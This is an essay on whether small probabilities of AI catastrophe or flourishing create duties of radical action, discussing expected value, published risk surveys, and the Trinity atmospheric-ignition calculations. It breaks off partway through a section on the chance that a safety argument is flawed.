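# Does a small probability of AI catastrophe or flourishing oblige us to take radical action?

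## The argument from small probabilities to large duties

Several companies aim to build artificial intelligence (AI) systems that would match or outdo people at nearly all work that otherwise takes human thought. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about what would happen if they succeeded. One possibility is AI catastrophe, meaning human extinction or permanent human disempowerment caused by AI. Another is AI flourishing, a future in which AI makes lives much longer, better or more numerous. Published estimates of how likely these outcomes are differ enormously, and more study may not bring them much closer together.

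People, companies and governments have to act in the meantime, and there is an argument that they should act drastically. It starts from a modest claim about probability and ends in a very immodest claim about duty:

1. AI catastrophe has a probability that nobody can reasonably dismiss.
2. The stakes are enormous, since they include at least the lives of everyone now alive.
3. Some act open to the agent (a person, a firm, a government) improves the odds.
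4. An agent ought to do whatever has the highest expected value. Or, more weakly, an agent ought to prevent great harm when the cost of doing so is bearable.
5. So the agent ought to take radical action.

A parallel version puts flourishing where catastrophe stands and ends in a duty to bring the technology about sooner.

Action can be radical in size, as when someone gives up most of their money or career, or a nation gives up much of its growth. It can also be radical in means, when it breaks ordinary moral or legal rules. An action can easily be radical in only one of these senses, since giving away nine tenths of a salary breaks no rule and sabotaging a data centre may take only an afternoon.

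A reader can accept premises 1 to 4 and still reject the conclusion, because the premises don't show that the radical act does better than every milder one. The weaker form of premise 4 also covers only bearable sacrifices, so it can require someone to give up most of their income only if that loss is bearable, which is a large part of what people disagree about.

The premises can also be denied. Some people think the dangerous technology is so far off that the risk is negligible. Hardly anyone disputes that extinction would be terrible, but on a person-affecting view (here, the view that only the interests of people who already exist count in the choice), the loss is billions of lives rather than the trillions that might otherwise follow. Premise 3 is false if nothing we can do changes the probability. Even if it is true, it doesn't help us decide what to do if nobody can tell whether an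 act raises or lowers that probability.

Premise 4 is a piece of moral theory, and its stronger form has a famous counterexample, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Consequentialism* calls Transplant. Five hospital patients will die without new organs, and a sixth, in for routine tests, is a match for all of them. Killing the sixth to share out the organs would save four lives on balance, but most people find the idea abominable. Counting a killing as worse than a death from disease doesn't fully answer the objection, because the five might be dying from attempted murders. The operation would then reduce the number of killings as well as deaths, and most people still think it wrong. Someone who shares that reaction can accept premises 1 to 3 and all the arithmetic and still reject action that is radical in means. The reaction gives no reason to reject action that is radical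 only in size, such as giving up one's own money or career, because that violates nobody's rights.

### Expected value with 8 billion lives at stake

The expected value of an act is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, then added up. Feldman (2006), in *Actual Utility, the Objection from Impracticality, and the Move to Expected Utility*, gives the usual formula. For an act *a* with possible outcomes O₁ to Oₙ, it is

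V(O₁) × Pr(O₁ | a) + … + V(Oₙ) × Pr(Oₙ | a),

where V is an outcome's value and Pr(O | a) is its probability if the agent does *a*. The essay *Tiny probabilities of great value* applies this to a choice between two charities. One is certain to save a single life, and the other has a 1% chance of saving 1,000. The gamble saves ten lives in expectation, although 99 times in 100 it saves nobody. (Push the same reasoning down to ever tinier chances of ever larger prizes and it becomes fanaticism, which many people find impossible to accept.)

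Suppose a safety programme would lower the probability of AI catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, say from 5% to 4.9%, and assume for simplicity that the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive. The programme would save 8 billion × 0.001, or 8 million, expected lives. A cut from 1% to 0.9% would save just as many, because the calculation depends only on the size of the reduction. The initial risk limits how large that reduction can be, since a risk of 0.01% cannot fall by 0.1 points, and a larger risk may also be easier to reduce. Otherwise, whether the risk is 2% or 20% is often less important than how much the programme would reduce it.

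For a single contributor, the relevant figure is the probability of making a difference, which is the chance that their own act changes whether the catastrophe occurs. If 10,000 people contribute equally to the programme, each has a 1 in 10 million chance of being the one whose help averts the catastrophe. Multiplying that chance by 8 billion lives gives 800 expected lives saved per contributor. So a contributor's help will almost certainly change nothing, but it can still be worth more in expectation than what most people achieve in a career.

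Dividing by 10,000 assumes, though, that every contributor adds the same amount. In a rough draft, *What We Together Do*, the British philosopher Derek Parfit (1988) separated joint efforts where this is true from those with a threshold. In his example, people pour pints of water into a cart bound for wounded men in a desert. Each pint gives every man a little more until the cart is full, after which any extra pint spills. If the safety programme needs 8,000 contributors and already has 10,000, one more adds nothing. If it is one contributor short, the next person is worth the whole 8 million. The figure of 1 in 10 million is a fair estimate for someone who has no idea where the threshold lies and has to spread belief over all these possibilities, but a much worse one for anyone who knows how well staffed the programme is.

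The calculation so far also assumes that the contribution does good. Suppose there is a 45% chance that it does equal harm instead, perhaps because the research makes dangerous systems easier to sell. The expected value is then 0.55 × 800 − 0.45 × 800, or 80 lives, a tenth of the original figure. Each further percentage point on the chance of harm removes another 16 lives, so the expected value reaches zero at 50%. If the same money could certainly save 100 lives elsewhere, a 45% chance of harm is enough to make the contribution the worse use of it. A person who cannot tell whether the chance of harm is 45% or 55% cannot tell whether the contribution is worth 80 lives or minus 80, which is a mild case of what philosophers call cluelessness. The result is more sensitive to premise 3 than to anything else, even though that premise looks like the least controversial part of the argument.

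### Choosing an act known not to be the best

This reasoning identifies the act that looks best on the evidence, which may not be the act that would turn out best, and "ought" can refer to either. Frank Jackson (1991), in *Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection*, illustrated the difference with a doctor choosing among three drugs, a case whose structure goes back to Donald Regan. Smith (2011), in *The "Prospective View" of Obligation*, discusses a later version by Michael Zimmerman that adds numbers. The patient has a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug B will certainly relieve it in part. Of drugs A and C, one would cure it completely and the other would kill the patient, and the evidence does not favour either.

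| Choice | If A is the cure | If C is the cure | Expected value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drug A | 50 | −100 | −25 |
| Drug B | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Drug C | −100 | 50 | −25 |
| No drug | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Any decent doctor prescribes B. Yet the doctor knows for certain that B is not the best drug in the cabinet.

Parfit calls an act objectively right if it is what the agent ought to do knowing all the morally relevant facts, and subjectively right if it is what the agent ought to do given what there is reason to believe at the time. The subjectively right act is not always the one most likely to be objectively right. In the drug case, B is subjectively right even though it has no chance of being objectively right, while A and C each have an even chance. In Parfit's own example, ten miners are trapped in one of two flooding shafts, and we don't know which. Closing the first gate would save all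 ten if they are in one shaft, and closing the second would save all ten if they are in the other. We ought to close a third gate, which would save nine wherever they are.

Parfit's subjective sense depends on what the agent has *reason* to believe. *Not knowing everything that matters*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, reports that he later gave separate names to two meanings of "subjective": wrong relative to the agent's beliefs, and wrong relative to the evidence. Someone who has talked themselves into a 90% chance of doom may be acting rightly relative to their beliefs when they upend their life over it. But the argument in premises 1 to 5 is meant to establish a duty that the evidence supports.

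Drug B is the basic case of hedging, which means choosing an option that does tolerably well across the possibilities, though it may be best in none. Moderate funding for AI safety is also a hedge, so the common complaint that it is bound to prove the wrong amount is no more a reason to reject it than to reject drug B. The funding will look wasteful afterwards if AI turns out harmless, and far too small if AI turns out deadly.

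It is less clear how far this favours moderation. Drug B has the highest expected value because a partial cure is worth nearly as much as a full one and death is very bad. If the full cure were worth more than 180 and the other values stayed the same, gambling on A or C would have the higher expected value. Someone who thinks AI flourishing is worth vastly more than the ordinary future is making roughly that change. The doctor also has a middle option with a guaranteed result, drug B. I doubt anyone has found its counterpart for AI, because going slowly and running a modest safety programme both have risks of their own.

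### When the probabilities are missing

Jackson's doctor faces risk in the narrow sense, because the evidence supports a definite probability for each outcome. Under deep uncertainty, the evidence does not support any single probability for the outcomes that matter, or does not reveal all the outcomes. AI looks much more like a case of deep uncertainty.

Smith describes a doctor in a similar position. Harry has a patient with a tremor and can either do nothing or try one of two treatments. He knows the possible outcomes of each option but cannot estimate their probabilities. The worst outcome of doing nothing has a value of −30 (the patient keeps the tremor and loses the use of a foot). The worst outcomes of the treatments have values of −110 and −160, because the patient might lose a hand with either one. A reliable senior colleague tells Harry that doing nothing does not maximise expected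 value, but doesn't tell him which treatment does. Smith thinks a conscientious doctor would still do nothing, which minimises the worst possible loss.

Smith is responding to Zimmerman, who used the three drugs to argue that the only "ought" that counts is the one tied to expected value. She argues that if knowingly picking a less-than-best drug shows that "ought" cannot mean "would in fact be best", then Harry's choice shows by the same reasoning that it cannot mean "has the highest expected value". Smith rejects as wild the conclusion that everyone should always minimise the worst loss, and blames the form of argument. But her case leaves a gap in premise 4, since an agent without probabilities has no expected value to maximise and needs some other rule. Harry's rule is not much help with AI, because if extinction is possible whatever a government does, every option has the same worst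 outcome and the rule gives no way to rank them.

Feldman thinks the problem arises even in easy cases. A real doctor can choose from at least 24,000 prescription drugs, in any dose or combination, and each choice could lead to thousands of different futures. Nobody can list these futures, let alone assign each a value and a probability. The usual reply, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that a standard of rightness need not also be a method for making decisions. For example, the standard for a good investment is its total return, but the best method may still be to buy an index fund without calculating anything. This reply saves the theory but is less useful to someone deciding what to do about AI. Investors trust index funds because of their long record, and no method for avoiding human extinction has such a record.

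### Chappell's moderate position

The philosopher Richard Chappell thinks that agnosticism about the probabilities is a reason to act. One can estimate the risk of a global catastrophe by noting that humanity has never wiped itself out, deferring to the experts on each danger, or weighing the arguments directly, and these methods give very different answers. An agnostic shouldn't rely entirely on the most optimistic one. Someone who gives a 10% chance to a model that puts the risk at 10%, and the rest to models that put it at zero, already has an overall estimate of 1%. Chappell considers anything from about 0.1% to 5% reasonable for all such catastrophes together this century. He leans towards 1%, but admits that the numbers are basically made up.

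Chappell concludes that society should spend a non-trivial but non-maximal amount on investigating and reducing the risk. Spending nothing would be imprudent, and so would spending 99.9% of the world's resources, because both stake everything on one view of the matter. The upper limit is harder to derive from premise 4 than it looks. A strict maximiser would keep spending until the next dollar did more good elsewhere, and with stakes this large, that point might come very late. To justify stopping earlier, one has to think that returns fall off quickly or that there is an independent reason to spread one's bets.

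Chappell's *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* applies the approach to AI. Chappell argues that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is only a matter of time and, given reasonable uncertainty, has at least a 1% chance of arriving within five years. Nobody can be confident that humanity would survive it for long, and even slower progress could gradually disempower people. Chappell concludes that credible near-term risks of this size warrant urgent research and precautionary measures, but leaves open what form the measures should take.

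Readers who replied to the post first disputed the probability. One put the chance of superintelligence in any given decade at far below 1%. Another saw some merit in deferring to experts but doubted that believers in near-term superintelligence qualify. This reader asked whether anyone should also give more than a 1% chance to the truth of Hinduism, which has many more believers, including professors. A third replied that superintelligence, unlike the supernatural, conflicts with no known law of nature, and estimated roughly that a 25% chance over the next century averages 2.5% a decade, which is still 0.5% for the coming decade if cut by a factor of five. The result depends entirely on the 25%, but it shows that someone must be very confident that superintelligence is not coming to treat its probability as negligible.

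The more damaging reply concerned premise 3. The reader who had put the chance far below 1% argued that, even at 1%, AI safety is neither neglected nor tractable, because companies and governments already take it seriously and nobody can do useful research on a technology that does not exist. Chappell answered at length on the probability but said he did not know enough about AI safety research to comment on the rest. This gap matters less for his own conclusion than it would for a radical one, because the research is partly meant to find out whether anything works, whereas someone about to give up a career or a fortune needs to know that beforehand.

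## The published estimates of AI catastrophe and flourishing

Chappell's 1% is one philosopher's guess. Several organisations have tried to do better by collecting guesses from many people who build, study or forecast AI. The estimates range from a small fraction of 1% to well over half, and much of that spread comes from differences in the questions asked.

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes the latest round, which the group ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 of them were eligible. They estimated the chance that future AI advances will cause what AI Impacts' *FAQ* calls "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment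 of the human species".

In a much smaller survey in February 2026, 59 leaders and prominent thinkers from AI safety and related fields estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. All of them were due to attend a summit on existential risk (the risk of extinction or a comparable permanent loss).

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has more than 300 experts, along with members of the public and superforecasters, who were unusually accurate in past forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the panel's forecasts from May and June 2026 for a catastrophe directly caused by AI that kills over a tenth of humanity within five years. Panellists considered a slow scenario, in which AI is only a capable assistant in 2030, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental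 and physical tasks.

| Who answered | Outcome | Median | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment caused by AI, no end date | 10% | 18.3% |
| AI safety leaders, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause | 25% | 34% |
| LEAP experts, May to June 2026 | AI kills more than 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid | – |

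The LEAP medians for 2030 are far lower, at 0.08% and 1%. They are also conditional on a scenario, so turning them into an overall forecast requires a view on how fast AI will progress. Someone who accepted both figures for 2100 and thought the two scenarios equally likely, with nothing in between, would forecast 6%.

The means are higher than the medians because a minority gave very high answers. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reports the quartiles of the December 2024 survey as 1%, 10% and 25%. The researchers disagreed widely, with a quarter putting the chance at 1% or less and another quarter at 25% or more. Someone who trusted them all equally, and averaged over them as Chappell averages over models, would end up near the mean of 18% rather than the median of 10%.

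### Why the estimates differ

Some of the disagreement is real. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with 22 people who disagreed about the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI before 2100. The concerned experts put it at 20% and the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) cites an earlier tournament, from late 2022, in which the median estimate for AI extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. Participants in that tournament spent months trying to persuade each other, for money, and few changed their minds.

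People who think existential risk is trivial rarely attend a summit on it, so the summit's median of 25% is a poor guide to what AI researchers in general believe. The AI Impacts survey may have a similar bias, since worried researchers may be more willing to fill it in. AI Impacts replies that its invitation doesn't mention risks, and that in 2023 the respondents who had thought little or very little about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median, 5%, as everyone else. Enthusiasts therefore probably didn't skew that year's median, but the 85% who never answered might have given different estimates. The latest survey probably also includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which publish less and less at the venues AI Impacts uses to find researchers.

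Small changes in how a question is asked can change the estimates far more than we would expect if they were measurements. In 2023 AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents to three versions of its extinction question. The median was 5% for the general version and for one limited to the next hundred years. It was 10% for a version about humans being unable to control advanced AI, although losing control is only one way AI could cause the outcome, and a narrower event cannot be more probable than a broader one that includes it. In another experiment, members of the public gave a median of 5% for human extinction when they answered in percentages. When they first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X", the median fell to about 1 in 15 million. AI Impacts knows of only one such result and doubts that it applies to researchers.

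The estimates also define catastrophe differently. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks a more than 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years under business as usual. A catastrophe there could mean a million deaths, about one person in 8,000, or $100 billion in losses, so the result is less severe than it sounds beside the estimates in the table. LEAP's threshold of 10% of humanity is much higher, though still well short of extinction, and it would exclude a future in which AI permanently takes control but kills few people.

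The term "disempowerment" is also ambiguous. One of the 59 safety leaders put extinction below 10% and thought permanent disempowerment much more likely, but added that such a future might not be bad. Another did not count a future as disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence. The 25% therefore includes some futures in which hardly anybody dies, so multiplying all of it by 8 billion deaths overstates the expected death toll.

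Individual forecasts often lack a date or depend on a condition. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several from 2026. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put extinction at about 50% without giving a time span, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, called 10% within a decade not unreasonable, though International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* also quotes him as saying "Nobody knows how to estimate it". His 10% is much more alarming than a 10% chance by 2100, because the risk would compound to about 54% by then if it continued at the same rate.

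Williams's condition points to a problem with nearly all the other estimates, which is that an optimistic forecast may already assume that governments will step in, as one of Hanania's readers noted. LEAP's experts and superforecasters give a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union will restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Suppose someone puts the risk at 2% because they expect strict rules. A minister who cites that 2% as a reason to have no rules would be rejecting the rules that kept the estimate low. Deciding on a policy requires one forecast with the policy and another without it, and hardly any published estimates come in such pairs.

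O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers, asking them to name their worries in their own words rather than to estimate probabilities. Portfolio reports that only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. AI Impacts considers that survey weaker than its own, because only 4% of those invited responded and the team excluded about a fifth of the completed answers. The two surveys could both be right, because the 3% reflects what comes to mind first, not how likely people think a disaster is. Someone may think extinction has a 10% chance and still worry mainly about fake videos. In AI Impacts' own latest survey, 83% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, against 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals.

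The estimates also go out of date. AI Impacts' newest answers are from 2024, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* found that its panel's expectations of AI's impact had risen in nine months. The LEAP medians suggest that experts connect bigger expected effects with a bigger expected disaster, though one doesn't have to imply the other.

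### Whether the numbers should guide policy

Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, think governments should ignore all such numbers. They point out that insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident because they have records of similar drivers, who form a reference class. Human extinction caused by AI has no reference class. People have suggested using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, but we can't infer from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

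A well-tested theory can sometimes make up for missing records. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact big enough to end civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small ones and can extrapolate, because the system is purely physical. The future of AI depends on technical progress and politics, and nobody has a comparable theory of either.

Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that a good record on other questions doesn't show that a forecaster can estimate very small risks. Two forecasters, F and G, predict many events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always states the true probability. G does too, except that G never goes below 1%, and so overstates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. If ε is G's floor of 0.01, their forecasts differ on only a fraction ε of the events. On those events, F's expected advantage is of the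 order of ε under the logarithmic score (the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened) and ε² under the Brier score (the squared gap between forecast and outcome). Averaged over all events, the advantage is only about ε² or ε³, which is tiny compared with the variation due to luck. To be 95% sure that F comes out ahead takes roughly 1/ε⁴ forecasts under the logarithmic score, or a hundred million, and 1/ε⁶ under the Brier score, or a trillion.

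Those totals are so large because the rare events are mixed with many ordinary ones. Someone who looked only at the events to which G gave 1% would find, after about 2,000 of them, that about 10 had happened rather than the expected 20, and would start to suspect G. Forecasts of extinction can't be tested this way, because there aren't 2,000 events that resemble it. The main obstacle is again the missing reference class, and the scoring argument adds less to it than the figure of a trillion makes it seem.

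The rest of their case is political. They say the state in a liberal democracy shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They don't object to companies or individuals who find forecasts helpful. This part of the argument therefore doesn't apply to someone deciding what to do with their own career, though that person faces the same shortage of evidence.

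A product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus replied that people who avoid numbers still make forecasts, only vaguer ones. When one person calls a risk "negligible" and another calls it "serious", neither can tell how much they disagree or what evidence would lead them to agree. Numbers also let people track how a forecast changes. In December 2021 Metaculus users put the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine before 2023 at 34%, and by 11 February 2022, while some commentators were still ruling it out, they had raised it to 70%. Russia invaded on 24 February. The example shows that forecasts of unusual events can be useful, but it lends little support to any particular figure for extinction by 2100, because war is a familiar kind of event and that question had an answer within months.

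The unreliability of these estimates is also a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, as a reader of the original essay pointed out. They write that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and likely to *increase* existential risk, but if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they can know that. They recommend policies that suit a range of estimates and do good even if the risk is negligible. The reader asked why the policies shouldn't also have to do good if the risk is high.

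They would presumably answer that the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict freedom, which is how they justify looking only for reasons why forecasts might be too high. This is a respectable principle about coercion, but it is not evidence that the risk is small. It is also not obvious that the burden falls on only one side, since people who build a possibly lethal technology impose a risk on everyone else, most of whom never agreed to it. And AI Impacts is right that a government choosing between rushing a technology and regulating it is relying on a guess about the future, whether or not anyone writes it down.

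So the critics have a good case against treating 10% as a measurement, but they give little reason to act as if the figure were zero. A sensible response is to han imprecise credence, which is a range of probabilities instead of a single number, though a range needs its own decision rule. The middle half of AI Impacts' respondents gave estimates from 1% to 25%, which can serve as a rough range, but the true probability may lie outside it.

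### Why flourishing is harder to estimate

A 10% chance of catastrophe does not imply a 90% chance of flourishing, because much of the other 90% may consist of outcomes in which AI never becomes powerful enough to transform anything.

AI Impacts does ask about good outcomes directly. Its respondents imagine that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, then divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" (such as rapid growth in human flourishing) to "extremely bad". *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports medians of 20% for extremely good and 5% for extremely bad in the first survey. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that in 2023, 68% of researchers thought good outcomes more likely than bad. Yet 48% of these optimists gave at least 5% to extremely bad outcomes, and 59% of the pessimists gave at least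 5% to extremely good ones.

Extinction is easy to recognise, but "extremely good" could mean a cure for malaria or trillions of happy lives, and the result of an expected-value calculation depends on which is meant.

LEAP forecasts specific benefits instead of using a vague word. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers a survey wave from June and July 2026. The median expert expects American life expectancy to reach 95 by 2100 if AI progress is rapid, compared with 85 if it is slow. With rapid progress, deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria would fall to 500,000 in 2050 rather than 1.65 million, and rich economies would grow at 5% a year instead of their recent 2%. Growth in emerging economies would stay close to 6%, roughly their rate in the 2000s.

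The same forecasters expect people's satisfaction with their lives to hardly change. The world average on a scale from 0 to 10 was 5.44 in 2025, and most of the median forecasts for 2040 are around 5.5 or 5.6, however fast AI advances. Perhaps wealth and health do less for people than one would hope, and the experts are forecasting very little flourishing. But they may be forecasting a good deal of it if people judge their lives against what they think possible and raise their standards as things improve. None of these figures is a *probability* of flourishing, and the scenario in which rapid progress brings the ten extra years of life also has a 10% chance of catastrophe.

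In the essay series *Better Futures*, the philosopher William MacAskill argues that survival and a good future are separate goals, because humanity could avoid extinction and still achieve only a small part of its potential, for instance under a permanent dictatorship. If the chance of survival is 75%, and futures in which we survive achieve on average 20% of the value of the best possible one, the expected value is 0.75 × 0.20, or 15% of the best. Making survival certain would raise it to 20%. Making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 75%, a gain twelve times as large.

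This result depends mostly on the invented 20%. Someone who thinks that an ordinary free and comfortable future is already 90% as good as it gets starts from 67.5%. For them, certain survival adds 22.5 points and perfecting the future adds only 7.5. Choosing between 20% and 90% is largely a judgement about what is valuable, so a better survey of AI researchers wouldn't settle it. Room for improvement, however large, is also only useful if someone today can improve the distant future in a way that lasts.

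### Decisions at 1% and at 25%

One of Hanania's readers thinks that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction call for very similar policies. For some decisions that is right, and a little algebra shows which. Let *p* be the probability of a catastrophe that would kill all 8 billion people, *f* the fraction of that risk that an act would remove, and *C* the lives that the same effort could save in another way. The act saves more lives in expectation when

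*p* × *f* × 8 billion > *C*,

that is, when *p* is above *C* / (*f* × 8 billion). If this threshold is below 1% or above 25%, it doesn't matter which end of the range is correct.

If a research programme removed a hundredth of the risk, using money that could otherwise save 200,000 lives, it would save more expected lives than the alternative whenever the probability of catastrophe was above 0.25%. At 1%, it would save 800,000 expected lives, and at 25% it would save far more.

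A ten-year halt to AI development is different, because the answer can depend on which estimate is used. Suppose a halt led to 1.1 million more deaths a year, or 11 million in all, borrowing LEAP's gap between rapid and slow progress for the three diseases in 2050. If it removed a twentieth of the risk, it would save 4 million expected lives at a 1% probability of catastrophe and 100 million at 25%. It would save more lives than it lost at any probability above 2.75%. If it removed half the risk, it would save more than it lost even at 1%, and if it removed none, it would lose more than it saved at any probability. The share of the risk that a halt would remove may therefore matter more to the debate than the probability of catastrophe.

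The risk estimate can also change what an individual should do. The safety programme in the earlier example cut the risk by a fiftieth, from 5% to 4.9%, saving 800 expected lives for each of its 10,000 contributors. If it cut the risk by the same fraction, each contributor's share would be 160 lives at a starting risk of 1% and 4,000 at 25%. By this arithmetic, someone whose present job in a vaccination campaign will save 500 lives should stay if the risk is 1% and leave if it is 25%.

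| Decision | At 1% | At 25% | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outside testing of the strongest systems, with compulsory incident reports | Yes | Yes | Cheap, and useful against smaller harms |
| More money for safety research, if it removes a hundredth of the risk | Yes | Yes | Threshold of 0.25% |
| Spending nearly all public money on AI safety | No | No | The last dollars would achieve little, and other services would collapse |
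| A ten-year halt that removes a twentieth of the risk | No | Yes | Threshold of 2.75% |
| Leaving work that will save 500 lives to join the safety programme | No | Yes | Threshold of about 3.1% |

The test compares only numbers of lives, so it won't persuade anyone who thinks some acts are wrong even when they save more people, as most people think about Transplant. It also leaves out future generations, and counting them would lower every threshold.

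AI researchers' opinions roughly fit the pattern. In AI Impacts' latest survey, 72% wanted more safety research, which makes sense at either end of the range. They split almost evenly on the best pace of development for the next five years, with 34% preferring faster progress, 29% the current speed and 34% slower progress. That balance may have shifted since. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a newer survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, although people could answer differently about the most advanced systems than about AI in general.

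## The Trinity test: how much evidence is enough

Physicists once faced a decision rather like the one about AI. During the Second World War, some scientists on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs for the United States, worried that a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere and kill everyone. Like AI forecasters, they lacked a reference class, because there had been no earlier nuclear explosions. But they had a good theory of how atomic nuclei behave, so they could calculate an answer, though it was hard to decide how far to trust it.

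### What the physicists calculated

*Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, by Horgan, gives the transcript of a 1991 interview with Hans Bethe, who led the project's theoretical division. In 1942, Bethe recalled, the physicist Edward Teller asked a small group at Berkeley what an atomic bomb would do to the air around it. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can fuse and release a lot of energy. If that energy made nearby nitrogen fuse too, the reaction might spread around the world. J. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to be head of the Los Alamos laboratory, was alarmed enough to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Bethe worked through the problem, found the reaction incredibly unlikely, and soon convinced Teller and Oppenheimer. Teller later had Emil Konopinski do the calculation more thoroughly at Los Alamos.

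The calculation compares how fast heated air gains energy from fusion with how fast it loses energy through radiation. Fusing nuclei release energy, and collisions pass it to the surrounding air, keeping the air hot. But collisions also pass energy to electrons, which radiate it away, and because air is transparent, most of that radiation escapes without heating anything nearby. The reaction can spread only if each newly heated region produces more energy than it loses.

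Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin set this out in a report dated August 1946. Wherever they were unsure, they deliberately exaggerated the danger, for instance by assuming that nitrogen reacts far more readily than they had reason to expect. Energy losses still exceeded gains at every temperature. The margin shrank at extremely high temperatures, but reaching them would take far bigger bombs than anyone was planning, and the air would then also lose energy in another way. They concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread. They also admitted a distant possibility that the air might burn in some less simple way, and called further work "highly desirable" because their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

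Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, quotes this ending to show that the people in charge set off the first bomb without knowing that it was safe. He treats the report as if it came before the explosion, but the first bomb, the Trinity test in New Mexico, went off on 16 July 1945, about thirteen months before the report's date. The decision to proceed must have rested on Bethe's estimate and on earlier work by Konopinski and others. Häggström's point may survive the correction, since the earlier case was probably weaker. Teller wrote in October 1945 that the physicists' conclusions before Trinity had depended on longer extrapolations from known facts. (He was defending the safety of the hydrogen bomb at the time, so he had a reason to play up the older doubts.)

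The people at the test were not equally confident. Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on whether the atmosphere would catch fire. Bethe told Horgan that he never thought about it that day because he was too worried that a part he had helped design would fail. James Conant, one of the project's senior administrators, briefly thought the air had ignited because the flash lasted much longer than he expected.

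Later work strongly supported Bethe. Physicists found it very hard to ignite even deuterium, a form of hydrogen that fuses much more easily than nitrogen. In 1979 two scientists at the Livermore weapons laboratory calculated that igniting the oceans would take a 20-million-megaton bomb and about twenty times as much deuterium as the oceans contain. But none of this evidence was available in 1945, so it can't show that the physicists had enough evidence when they went ahead.

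### Compton's three in a million

People who retell the story often say that Compton set a limit on the acceptable risk. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* traces this claim to a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had talked with him. According to Buck, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the earth had been more than about three in a million, but calculations put it slightly lower.

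There are good reasons to doubt this. When the radiation physicist Horace Dudley repeated the figure in 1975, Bethe replied that no such probability had ever existed and that ignition was "simply impossible". Bethe thought that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton, who had never seen the calculations and so went on worrying. Philip Ball, writing in Nautilus, adds that many of Buck's quotations match Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word, and wonders how much of the interview took place. The 1946 report doesn't contain a probability of ignition. It compares energy lost with energy gained, and it is hard to see how anyone could derive three in a million from that ratio. The figure has also changed in the retelling. Horgan gives it as one in *three million*, which is nine times smaller.

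The limit is also hard to reconcile with another statement Buck quotes from Compton, that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to run the chance of ending mankind. Accepting a risk of just under three in a million still means running that chance, and with about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, it amounts to almost 7,000 expected deaths. The comparison with the Nazis also no longer applied by the day of the test, because Germany had surrendered two months earlier.

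Bethe replied that ignition is not a matter of probabilities. He was right about nitrogen, since the laws of physics either allow the reaction to spread or they don't. But a physicist in 1942 could still be more or less confident about which was true, and that confidence is a credence. Bethe (1946) himself had called the public's concern "very well taken" and said that it needed detailed examination, which would have been unnecessary if there were no chance of being wrong.

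### The chance that the calculation is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula for this kind of doubt. A safety report can only give the probability of disaster *if its argument is sound*. The overall probability also has to cover the case in which the argument is flawed:

P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if it is flawed) × P(flawed).

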